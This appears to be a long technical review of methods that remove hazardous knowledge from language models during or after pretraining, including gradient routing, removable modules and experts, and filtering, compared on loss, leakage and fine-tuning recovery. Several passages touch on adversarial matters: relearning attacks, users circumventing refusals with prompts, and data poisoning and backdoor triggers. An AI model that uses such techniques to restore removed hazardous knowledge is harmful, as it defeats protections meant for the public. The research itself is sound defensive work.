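Raw losses are hard to interpret, because a drop from 3 to 2 takes far more training than a drop from 10 to 9. Shilov and colleagues therefore converted each loss into the amount of compute with which an ordinary, unfiltered model would reach it. They fitted the curve

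$$\ell = \alpha\, C^{-\beta}$$

to four unfiltered models of 34 to 254 million parameters, where $\ell$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. They express the result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% on biology means that an unfiltered model would know as much biology after 5% of the full training compute. A negative penalty means that the model did better than the unfiltered one.

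| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology. On the neighbouring subjects it came between the two filters, and on general subjects it did worse than both. The biology figures differ more than they seem to, because the filters left the equivalent of 5% and 4% of the compute, while SGTM left 1%. But the 1% is an extrapolation, since the smallest model in the fit used about 1.8% of the largest model's compute.

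Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than either filter. They compared whole training runs and found that, at any given loss on general or neighbouring subjects, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter. This is a good measure of selectivity, but a developer would use the finished models, and the choice between those is less clear. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM removes somewhat more knowledge of biology but also much more of medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The strict filter removes even more of those three subjects and less biology than SGTM, so SGTM looks better than the strict filter unless general knowledge matters most.

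Repeating the experiment with articles on the military and warfare as forget data produced the same pattern of results. The model trained with Cloud and colleagues' activation masks finished with losses on biology and general subjects about as high as the weakly filtered model's were a fifth of the way through its training.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much less the model learned about general subjects when trained with SGTM. The introduction gives 6%, the results section gives 5%, and the appendix that explains the calculation gives both. Rounding may explain the difference. Neither figure includes any extra time that the masks add to each training step.

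Both figures are also relative to the unfiltered model. A developer who wants to remove biology would more likely compare SGTM with a filter, and that gap is larger. At a penalty of 5%, SGTM's general knowledge corresponds to about 14% less compute than the weak filter's and 17% less than the strict filter's.

Deletion accounts for only part of SGTM's strong result, and limiting what the model learns in the first place seems to account for some of the rest. Even before ablation, the full SGTM model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology. Labelled biology could change only one attention head and 64 hidden units per block, and these learned the subject poorly. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the forget part to 256 units and let all data update the embeddings and the second MLP matrices, the penalty before ablation fell to 30%. After ablation it was 88%, which is less removal than with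 either filter.

All these comparisons use loss as a stand-in for capability. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that their models are too small to get meaningful scores on a test such as WMDP. They did check whether a few extreme tokens caused the increase in loss, and found higher losses across biology tokens in general. This still doesn't show that the model would fail at a biological task.

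### How quickly the biology returns

For the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all parameters of each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model. Each step contained about 260,000 tokens of biology.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
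| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The biology articles in the corpus contain about 137 million tokens. The SGTM model needed about two thirds of that amount to relearn biology, whereas the RMU model needed about a tenth. RMU had left most of the knowledge in place. SGTM resisted relearning as well as the strict filter, which had removed four subjects, and its biology loss was higher than the strict filter's during the first 150 steps.

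The difference between 325 and 350 steps is too small to mean much. All four results are multiples of 25, so the two models may be one measurement apart.

SGTM's lower general ability could also slow its recovery, since a weaker model learns new material less well. To test this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose loss on general subjects was about the same as SGTM's final loss. They used step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one.

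In this comparison, SGTM and the weakly filtered model recovered in about the same number of steps. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, before the two curves merged. Shilov and colleagues suggest that SGTM removed some of the knowledge only superficially, and that this part came back easily while most of the knowledge returned slowly. The result supports their claim that general weakness can't explain why SGTM holds up so much better than RMU, but it doesn't show that SGTM is harder to undo than filtering.

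A user can also supply the missing knowledge without fine-tuning, by pasting it into the prompt, and a model with good general abilities may then be able to work with it. Shumailov and colleagues raised this objection to unlearning in general. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that filtered models are vulnerable in this way, expect the same of SGTM, and reply that removal should be one layer of defence among several. The vulnerability limits what either filtering or routing can achieve against someone who already has the relevant documents, but it gives no reason to prefer filtering to routing.

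### Larger models and stronger filters

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. They find that SGTM's leakage decreases as models grow from 8 to 64 million parameters, but even the largest of these is far smaller than any model that could help with a biological weapon. They also say that biology's share of the Wikipedia corpus, nearly 4%, is probably larger than the share of hazardous text in real training data. Rarer forget data would give the forget parameters less to learn from, and neither experiment shows whether knowledge from unlabelled examples would still end up in those parameters.

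Work from 2026 answers some of this, though none of it repeats the Wikipedia experiment at a larger size. The closest, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), trained modular models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters from scratch, with separable data only 1% the size of the main corpus. Its method, GRAM, performed similarly to data filtering at every size, and it caused substantially more forgetting than filtering when only half the data was labelled. Both results agree with the earlier experiments, but GRAM differs too much from SGTM for them to count as a replication.

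Masking itself also works in larger models. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) continued the pretraining of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and used gradient masks to store personal details of invented people in chosen parameters. The models' scores on general benchmarks changed little. However, separate facts about invented people are much easier to isolate than a field of science, which overlaps with related knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lowered a 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology section of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, by 48.4 percentage points, but it started from a model that had already been trained.

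Filtering has since improved. The filters in the Wikipedia experiment drop whole articles, while Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, drop individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to remove medicine and keep biology. At equal loss on medical text, filtering tokens preserved more biology than filtering documents. For the largest models, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the compute to match the token-filtered model's loss on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable decline on other subjects.

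By the same measure, SGTM's 99% penalty corresponds to 1/100. The subjects, corpora and model sizes differ too much to rank the methods on these numbers. Still, the kind of filter that SGTM outperformed in the Wikipedia experiment is no longer the best available.

Rathi and Radford also question the premise that filtering needs excellent labels. A poor classifier made their filters less effective, but lowering its threshold to catch more medical text recovered much of the effect when the model had enough pretraining compute. This partly answers the argument from labelling errors, but it also removes more harmless, useful text and doesn't help with hazardous text that the classifier ranks as harmless.

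Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also tested how well a new method resists relearning. They removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on the rest. Every 50 steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which pushes the whole network toward predicting medical text badly. They then measured how many tokens of medical articles each model had to train on to match an unfiltered model's loss on such articles. The largest models needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering, 0.23 million after token filtering and 2.09 million after their own method. With RMU applied on top of document filtering, they needed 0.15 million.

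These counts are far below the 85 million tokens of the weakly filtered Wikipedia model. But relearning counts are hard to compare across experiments. The two tests use different corpora and target losses, and Glarou and Jaggi also gave the attacker the fastest learning rate and schedule for each model. In their experiment, active suppression delayed recovery about twenty times as long as document filtering did, whereas SGTM only matched the filters in its own experiment. Glarou and Jaggi leave a comparison with SGTM to future work. They also didn't vary the quality of their classifier, so it is unknown how well their method works when the classifier misses documents.

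## Why unlabelled examples may follow labelled ones

A label that is good enough for routing a document is also good enough for deleting it. Routing therefore needs some advantage on the documents that the classifier missed, and Cloud and colleagues propose absorption as the source of that advantage. Their hypothesis has three steps:

1. Labelled examples build features in the forget parameters. A feature is an internal quantity that responds to some property of the input, such as a neuron that becomes active on Spanish text.
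2. These features also respond to related examples without a label. Because the forget parameters take part in every prediction, they reduce the model's error on those examples too.
3. Little error is then left for the retain parameters to learn from, so they don't build the same features.

Unlabelled examples may also strengthen the features that absorb them, which would make the effect feed on itself.

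If the hypothesis holds, ablation removes much of what the model learned from the missed documents, whereas a model trained on filtered data keeps everything it learned from them. If the hypothesis fails, the retain parameters learn from those documents about as well as a filtered model would, and the developer has given up some general ability without any benefit.

### A model small enough to solve

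To see when absorption should occur, suppose every forget example has the target 1, and a classifier labels 80% of them. The model predicts $r+f$, where $r$ is a retain parameter and $f$ a forget parameter, and both start at zero. Labelled examples change only $f$, while unlabelled ones change both. Every example produces the same error, so $r$ moves a fifth as far as $f$. Training stops when the sum reaches 1, with $r = 1/6$ and $f = 5/6$, so deleting $f$ leaves a prediction of about 0.17. With filtering, $r$ alone would train on the unlabelled 20% until it reached 1.

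In this version $r$ learns less only because $f$ has already reduced the error. Each unlabelled example still changes both parameters equally. A network with more than one layer can also give the retain parameters a smaller share of each update. Let each part of the model contribute the product of two weights, one leading into a hidden unit and one leading out. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error times the other weight, so a path with large weights learns faster than one with small weights. If all the weights start at 0.1 and the forget weights grow by a factor $E$, the retain weights, which receive a fifth of the updates, grow by $E^{0.2}$. Training stops when

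$$(0.1\,E)^2 + (0.1\,E^{0.2})^2 = 1$$

This gives $E \approx 9.87$, and the retain path contributes only 0.025 to the prediction. Ward and colleagues use "absorption" only for this smaller share of each update, while the original hypothesis also covers the smaller error.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of retain parameters to forget parameters. In the Spanish experiment, each block had 1,984 retain hidden units and 64 forget units, a ratio of 31 to 1. The table gives the retain paths' contribution for both ratios.

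| Model | One retain path per forget path | 31 retain paths per forget path |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights | 17% | 86% |
| Pairs of weights, starting at 0.1 | 2.5% | 64% |
| Pairs of weights, starting at 0.01 | 0.06% | 2% |

So absorption can be almost complete or almost absent, depending on details unrelated to the labels. The example has no retain data and its forget examples are identical, so it can't show how much a real network absorbs.

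### The DEMix contrast

The second step of the hypothesis explains why DEMix, which has separate experts, failed when labels were missing. An unlabelled forget story passes only through the retain expert. What the forget expert has learned about trees and forests can't reduce the error on that story, so the retain expert has to learn about them itself. In the example above, this amounts to training $r$ without $f$.

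Cloud and colleagues take this failure as support for absorption. The failure is consistent with absorption, but DEMix also differs from their method in other ways. For example, it replaces every MLP in the network and has no counterpart to their negative multipliers.

A cleaner test would keep one architecture and switch off the forget parameters only when the model trains on an unlabelled forget example. SGTM already switches them off for retain examples, so researchers could run the test by labelling some Spanish stories as retain data. If shared predictions cause absorption, the retain parameters should learn much more from those stories than from unlabelled ones. Shilov and colleagues kept Spanish out of the retain group, so their experiments don't make this comparison.

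Routing the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream also aligned "Oregon" and "Texas" with that entry. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because language models tend to give related words similar output weights anyway. "Oregon" may align with the entry only because "California" does, without any change in where in the network the model learned about Oregon.

### Measuring leakage

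Shilov and colleagues put a number on absorption in their bilingual models. They first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve from Spanish tokens to Spanish loss. They then took the Spanish loss of an SGTM model after ablation and read off how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach it, interpolating between the two nearest models. Leakage compares this number with the unlabelled Spanish that the SGTM model saw:

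$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

In the worked example, 20% of the Spanish tokens (144 million) were unlabelled. After ablation, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

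Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed. To match the SGTM model in the example, a filter could miss only 965,000 of the 718 million Spanish tokens, so it would have to catch 99.87% of them. SGTM needed labels for 80%.

This is the strongest quantitative evidence for absorption, but the 0.7% figure compares numbers of tokens, not how much the models learned. A model learns far more from the first million tokens of a language than from the last million, so an ablated model with a leakage of 0.7% could still have much more than 0.7% of the knowledge an ordinary model gains from 144 million tokens.

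Shilov and colleagues also left the per-token correction out of their main experiments, to make model sizes easier to compare. Some of the Spanish loss may therefore come from suppressed words, and if so, the true leakage is higher than measured.

The labels were also missing at random. There were four labelled Spanish stories for every unlabelled one, all using the same vocabulary and grammar, so the forget parameters had ample data from which to learn features that also fit the unlabelled stories. A real classifier might miss all the texts about one laboratory technique. The forget parameters would then have no labelled examples of that technique to learn from, and absorption would depend on how much the technique has in common with the rest of the subject.

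A relearning test could show whether the retain parameters hold as little Spanish as the leakage figure implies. The ablated SGTM model and the ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens start from the same loss. If both improve at the same speed when fine-tuned on Spanish, the leakage figure is probably about right. If the SGTM model improves much faster, its retain parameters had learned more Spanish than the loss indicated.

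The closest existing evidence is the relearning test Shilov and colleagues ran on their Wikipedia models, and it is not especially favourable. The SGTM model and the weakly filtered model had both trained on the biology in articles about other subjects. If absorption had kept most of that biology out of the retain parameters, the SGTM model should have relearned biology more slowly than a filtered model of similar general ability, but it didn't. Its biology loss was higher before fine-tuning, so absorption may have had some effect, but the effect apparently didn't last through fine-tuning.

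### Where the gradients go

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. They ran new English and Spanish stories, without masks, through a model trained with complete labels and recorded how strongly each story would change the forget and retain parameters. The two groups of parameters differ in size, so they divided the norm of each group's gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norm of the group's weights.

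By this measure, Spanish stories mainly changed the forget parameters and English stories mainly changed the retain parameters. The forget parameters received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, while the retain parameters received only slightly stronger updates from English than from Spanish.

The last result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. An unlabelled Spanish story changes the retain parameters almost as strongly as an English one, so it is unclear why those parameters learn so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. For example, updates from different Spanish stories might largely cancel out, but the experiment didn't measure this.

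They nevertheless conclude that the gradients confirm absorption, which seems too strong. The test was run after training, when the forget parameters had already learned from every Spanish story in the corpus. It shows which part of the network would learn from one more unlabelled story at that point, but not which part learns from unlabelled stories early in training, when neither part has any Spanish features and the retain parameters could develop them first.

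Dividing by the norm of the weights can also mislead. In the example with pairs of weights, the gradient norm divided by the weight norm always equals the size of the error for both the forget path and the retain path. A researcher using this measure would see no difference between them, even though the forget path ends up producing 97.5% of the output. The measure can also overstate the forget parameters' share of the change. If all weights are of similar size, the retain weights, which are 31 times as numerous, have a norm about 5.6 times as large, since the norm grows with the square root of the number of weights. A Spanish story could then produce a relative gradient three times as large in the forget parameters and still change the retain parameters more in total.

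Ward and colleagues looked for the same separation in exploratory reinforcement learning experiments in toy environments and did not find a strong one. They report this in one sentence and give no measurements. They call their evidence for absorption weak, and note that GRAFT's results may come partly from the model trying fewer undetected hacks or from those hacks producing smaller updates.

The negative result with GRAFT doesn't refute absorption, because gradient norms are an imperfect measure of it and the setting was different. The pretrained model beneath GRAFT's adapters may already contain many of the relevant features, so the adapters have less to learn. Still, the most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from one small bilingual model and hasn't been clearly reproduced in another setting.

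### When the remaining parameters depend on the deleted ones

Absorption requires the forget and retain parameters to work together on each prediction. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to isolate text that a model had memorised and found that the retain parameters can come to rely on working with the forget parameters.

Researchers first trained small models in the ordinary way on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each, then tried to locate and delete the neurons that stored the repeated stories. This damaged the models' general ability more than deleting memorised strings of random tokens did. Memorised natural text seems to be stored in much the same places as general knowledge of the language.

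Ghosal and colleagues then used gradient masks so that repeated text could change only one group of neurons in each layer, the memorisation neurons, and all other text could change only the rest. The resulting model learned slowly and ended with a clearly higher loss on new stories, even with all its neurons in place. They attribute this to the lack of shared neurons that learn from all the data. Deleting the memorisation neurons raised the loss further, and this increase grew as training went on. The other neurons had never received a gradient from the repeated text, but they had adapted to the presence of the memorisation neurons. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation and prove that it occurs in a simplified two-layer linear network.

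This experiment provides another explanation for low leakage, though it doesn't test absorption directly because all the repeated text was labelled. The retain parameters might learn a good deal of Spanish from unlabelled stories, but in a form that works only together with the forget parameters. Ablating the forget parameters would then produce a high Spanish loss even though much of the knowledge remained in the retain parameters.

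SGTM trains on retain data with the forget parameters switched off, which should reduce this dependence for English. This training has no comparable effect for Spanish, because the model never has to predict Spanish text, labelled or unlabelled, without the forget parameters. This is another reason to run a relearning test on the Spanish models.

The remedy in *Memorization Sinks* is to give up strict separation. Each repeated sequence has its own set of memorisation neurons, which are active only when that sequence appears. The remaining neurons are shared and learn from all the training text. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the shared neurons accumulate what many texts have in common, while training on other texts keeps overwriting the details of any one sequence in them. The memorisation neurons are protected from this overwriting, so the details collect there.

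They tested the method on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Switching off the memorisation neurons closed more than half the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories, and loss on held-out text was as low as after ordinary training. The shared neurons still held some of the memorised text, but the harm to general ability had largely disappeared.

The same reasoning suggests that shared neurons would work poorly for removing a field of knowledge. Basic facts of biology recur in thousands of documents, so they should accumulate in the shared neurons just as grammar does. Shilov and colleagues tested a variant of SGTM that they say closely resembles this method, with shared attention layers and shared output matrices. On Wikipedia, it kept more general ability than standard SGTM, but its trade-off between general ability and forgetting biology was worse than with standard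 SGTM or either filter. The best amount of sharing therefore seems to depend on whether a developer wants to remove particular texts or a whole subject.

### How far the size trend reaches

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. Larger models leaked less at every share of unlabelled Spanish tested. The forget part had 64 hidden units and one attention head per block in every model, so its share of the hidden units fell from 12.5% in the smallest model to 3.1% in the largest. In the invented example, more competition from retain parameters increases leakage, so something else about the larger models or their training must have more than offset this effect.

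The larger models' lower leakage may not be due to their size, because the amount of training data grew along with the models. The largest trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, so its forget parameters were trained on far more labelled Spanish, which may have given them better features. More data also increases the denominator of the leakage ratio. The network may keep some Spanish after ablation however few stories lack a label, for example because both languages update the embeddings. If this contribution stayed roughly constant, leakage would fall as the number of unlabelled tokens rose, even if absorption did not improve. Training all four models on the same number of stories would help separate these explanations.

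Shilov and colleagues contrast the trend with research on data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious documents in a training corpus. The number of documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew, which suggests that larger models need more accurate filters. If leakage keeps falling, routing would instead need less accurate labels as models grow. But attackers design poisoned documents to have a strong effect, so these experiments may not show how much a model learns from ordinary documents that a classifier missed.

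The trend covers three doublings in model size, from 8 to 64 million parameters. From 64 million, it takes four more doublings to reach 1 billion and more than ten to reach 100 billion. The trend is a good reason to measure leakage at 1 billion parameters, where many research groups can still afford the training runs. It is very weak evidence about leakage at 100 billion, and the 0.7% figure shouldn't be applied to other subjects at any size.

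The 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models can't extend the curve, because nobody knows how much biology their unlabelled articles contained, so the ratio can't be calculated. A larger test would need a corpus in which researchers know every forget document and hide some of the labels. The test would be more informative if they hid the labels that a real classifier gets wrong.

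## Building models with parts that can be switched off

In the experiments described so far, the developer deletes the forget parameters, but some of the knowledge in them has legitimate uses. Knowledge of virology, for example, helps both vaccine researchers and people trying to build biological weapons, so a developer might want to offer vetted laboratories a full model and everyone else a restricted one. Training a model to refuse is a weak restriction because the knowledge stays in the weights and users find prompts that get around the refusals. Training a separate model for each group on data filtered for that group is more dependable, but it multiplies the cost of pretraining.

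Gradient routing could produce both models in one training run. The developer would run the network with the forget parameters for authorised users and without them for the public, or delete them before publishing the weights. The full model must also be good at the restricted subject. The SGTM model from the Wikipedia experiment would not meet this requirement, because it had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before ablation.

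### GRAM's core and modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* takes this approach with GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds several small MLPs, the auxiliary modules, to each layer of a Transformer, one for each restricted subject. Each layer also has a large core MLP that always runs. The layer's output is the sum

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

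where $E_i$ is module $i$ and the switch $m_i$ is 1 or 0. GRAM has no learned router that decides which modules process a token. The label on the data sets the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards. Everything outside the modules, including attention and embeddings, belongs to the core.

Each labelled batch contains one kind of data. The table shows what happens to general text and to virology, with the researchers' settings for an 800-million-parameter model.

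| Batch | Share of such batches | Active parts | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 80% | core | core |
| General text | 20% | core and one random module | both |
| Virology | 50% | core and virology module | virology module |
| Virology | 50% | core and virology module | both |

Two of GRAM's three settings appear in the table. Core robustness, here 20%, is the share of general batches that run with a random module switched on. Auxiliary spread, here 50%, is the share of restricted batches that also update the core. The third setting, the auxiliary factor, is how many times more often than usual a restricted subject appears in training. It was 4 for one of the model's four subjects and 3 for the others.

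Letting virology update the core improves the full model but makes the public model less restricted. The researchers measured both effects with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training compute that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 is the same as a compute penalty of 40%. In a 26-million-parameter model of children's stories, raising the spread from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on, and from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose module was off.

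Core robustness is necessary because the core has to work both with and without the modules. When it was 0, the story model had a ratio of 0.98 on general stories with every module off, but only 0.87 with one on. When it was 1, the core never trained alone, and the model's ratio with every module off fell to 0.79. Something similar happened to the retain parameter in the earlier two-parameter example. Core robustness settings between 0.4 and 0.8 gave a ratio of about 0.93 whether every module was off or one was on.

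### GRAM compared with separately trained models

For their main test, the researchers trained the 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The general papers had the same format as the restricted ones, so a model couldn't improve on virology just by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

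The GRAM study compared five models trained separately on filtered data with five versions of a single model, one with every module off and four with one module on. On average, GRAM matched the filtered models on general text, on the subject it kept and on the subjects it removed, using a fifth of the total training compute. With the virology module on, its compute ratio on virology was about 0.98. Setting a module's switch between 0 and 1 gave intermediate ability in that subject and left general performance unchanged. The four modules together made the model about a quarter larger.

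The restricted versions also resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models. The researchers trained each model on 512 passages from a removed subject, about half a million tokens, and recorded the lowest loss it reached. The same fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary on the data it should forget.

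A simpler method did about as well in this comparison. It trains a model only on general data, freezes it and then trains a small adapter for each restricted subject. Deleting the adapters leaves the frozen model, which was never trained on the restricted data. A developer who has complete labels and uses only one restricted subject at a time may therefore not need gradient routing.

GRAM's modules worked together better than the adapters, which interfered with each other when combined. GRAM's virology performance was the same with all four modules on as with one, even though no batch in this experiment had trained more than one module. If every combination of the four modules works, one training run yields 16 versions of the model.

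GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. In a 400-million-parameter model, the researchers hid half of the labels, ran every unlabelled batch through the whole network and let it update all the parameters. With all modules off, GRAM's ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60. Filtering and adapters both had a ratio of 0.85, because they have to treat unlabelled text as general text. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

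This result fits the absorption hypothesis and extends the evidence for it to realistic subjects and a model six times the size of the largest bilingual one, though the researchers say they haven't tested the hypothesis directly. The experiment is also an incomplete test of access control, because they measured only the version with every module off. To get good results, they had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of the width of an ordinary MLP, and it is unknown whether modules that small would still produce a good full model.

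### What changes with scale

The researchers repeated the comparison with fully labelled data in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data along with the model size. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as models got larger, for GRAM, adapters and filtering. They suggest that a small model improves on virology mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can also learn from other text. A larger share of a big model's improvement is specific to virology, so removing the virology data or module harms its performance on virology more.

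Removal also seemed to resist fine-tuning better in larger models, but the test was relatively weaker for them. The fine-tuning set stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew. That was over a fifth of the tokens the 50-million-parameter model had originally seen on each restricted subject, but about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. This may explain at least part of the trend.

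The largest model also did better on virology with its module on than the trend predicted, which the researchers consider an artefact. Large training runs add up the gradients of many small batches before each step, and in the smaller GRAM models, gradients from general text had diluted those from restricted text. The researchers had compensated with a higher auxiliary factor. At 5 billion parameters they kept the gradients separate but did not lower the factor again. In a check at 200 million parameters, separating the gradients raised the ratio on retained subjects substantially, from 0.75 to 1.11. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

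All these models had only been pretrained. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning could strengthen or weaken the separation, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* does not establish which. It also reports no test in a production setting and states that building GRAM into one would likely take significant effort.

### Adding a removable part to a finished model

Because GRAM has to be present from the start of pretraining, it can't help a developer who already has a trained model. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, tried adding the removable part later. They wanted to undo the effect of corrupted training examples on small image classifiers when the developer has found only some of those examples. The corrupted examples included images with wrong labels and images with a hidden mark that makes the model predict an attacker's chosen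 label.

REM first adds new, randomly initialised capacity to the finished network. It then applies an unlearning method to the original part, using only the known bad examples, until the network stops giving the wrong labels. This also damages general performance, so REM repairs the model by training on all the data, including bad examples that nobody has found. During the repair, every example passes through the whole original part but only some of the new neurons. Each example has its own random selection of new neurons, except that the known bad examples all share one selection, which directs the corruption into those neurons. REM keeps applying the unlearning method to the original part throughout the repair, then deletes the new part.

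The researchers tested REM with three kinds of corruption and with 10% to 100% of the bad examples known. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, they scored each model by multiplying its accuracy on clean test images by its rate of correctly labeling corrupted ones. REM's average score was 73.4%. Retraining from scratch without the known bad examples scored 48.5%, because a network can learn the attacker's mark again from a few undiscovered examples.

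Redirection made a fairly small difference on average in Schoepf and colleagues' ablation, although they call it essential. REM averaged 69.8% without it, and the standard errors for the two versions were 1.4 and 1.8 points. The unlearning method alone scored 56.4%, so most of REM's improvement came from combining it with a repair step. These averages cover 30 combinations of corruption and discovery rate, and redirection may matter much more in some of them. REM also has no full version for authorised users, because they would have no reason to want the corrupted behaviour restored.

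### How REX moves knowledge into new experts

Jin and colleagues apply a related idea to large language models. Their method, REX (relocating into removable experts), works on mixture-of-experts models that have already been pretrained. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that scores every expert for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted according to their scores. The version of Qwen3.5 in these experiments has 35 billion parameters. Each of its 40 layers has 256 experts and runs eight of them per token, alongside one that is always active.

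REX starts by counting how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general web text. In each layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference, along with the router weights that score them. Counting selections on hazardous text alone would also favor experts that the router selects often for all text. The original experts stay in the model, but REX scales them down, by half in the biology experiment on Qwen3.5, so that they compete less with their copies.

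Next, REX applies gradient masks so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router, while general text updates only the original experts and the router. For general text, REX also excludes the new experts before the router makes its selection, so the original experts learn to work without them. SGTM similarly switches off the forget parameters for retain data. Attention layers, embeddings and the experts that are always active don't change during this stage.

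Two extra losses teach the router to make the same separation without labels, which it will need when the model is in use. Let $w$ be the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts. With the settings for Qwen3.5, the first loss on hazardous text is

$$6\,\max(0,\;0.75-w)$$

and on general text it is

$$\max(0,\;w-0.02)$$

The loss is therefore zero if the new experts receive at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. The factor of 6 makes a shortfall on hazardous text count more than an excess on general text.

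An expert can still win one of the eight places on general text with very little weight, so the second loss looks at the ranking. If $s_K$ is the score of the eighth-best original expert and $h_{\max}$ the best score of any new expert, each general token contributes

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-(s_K-h_{\max})\big)$$

with $\delta = 0.1$. If the two scores are 2.00 and 1.95, the loss is 0.05. It reaches zero once the new expert is at least 0.1 behind. After this training, the new experts received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on biology text across three models, compared with 17% to 27% before it.

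REX then deletes the new experts and applies RMU to some of the remaining ones to scramble the leftover hazardous knowledge. To get the full model, the developer puts the deleted experts back.

"Relocating" only loosely describes what happens to the knowledge in some of these experiments. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 with biology, Jin and colleagues set the learning rate of the copied experts to zero, so hazardous text changed only the router. The new experts held only what was copied from the originals. The separation came from sending hazardous text to the new experts while weakening the originals and training them on other text.

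### Two versions of Qwen3.5

WMDP-Bio, the biology section of the hazardous-knowledge test, has four answer options per question, so guessing gives 25%. The original Qwen3.5 scored 83.2%. After REX, it scored 80.8%, and deleting the new experts lowered this to 32.4%. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, deleting them lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.2%.

The original model scored 82.4% on MMLU, and the public version scored 5.2 points lower after the whole procedure. More than half of this loss came from ten biology and health subjects, where accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9%. Jin and colleagues regard this as a sign that REX removes knowledge rather than just the answers to one test, but it also makes the public model less useful to a medical student. When they used RMU alone, the model scored 44.1% on WMDP-Bio and its MMLU score didn't fall.

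As a control, they checked whether deleting any eight experts per layer would have the same effect, using a different model, Intern-S2, before the RMU cleanup. Deleting random original experts left its WMDP-Bio score at 78.9% on average over five attempts, almost unchanged from 79.4%. Deleting the new experts lowered it to 64.3%, with nearly the same MMLU score.

The control rules out general damage, but it is easy to pass because eight random experts out of 256 handle at most about 3% of the routing on average, while REX deliberately sends most biology text through the new experts. A more demanding comparison would be to delete the original experts that biology text used most, before any relocation. This would show how much of the drop comes from REX's training and how much from removing heavily used parts of the network.

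### What each step of REX contributes

An ablation on Intern-S2 tests the relocation steps one at a time. The scores below are for WMDP-Bio, before the RMU cleanup. The full-model scores are calculated from the drops that Jin and colleagues report.

| Version | With new experts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient masks only | 84.2% | 68.4% |
| Masks and exclusion of new experts on general text | 84.0% | 70.2% |
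| Masks and router losses | 80.7% | 65.9% |
| All three | 79.4% | 64.3% |

Gradient masks, together with the copied and weakened experts, account for most of the removal. With both, the model scores 68.4% after deletion, compared with 83.4% for the original model. Jin and colleagues didn't test a version without the masks, so the table doesn't show how much of the effect comes from masking and how much from copying and weakening.

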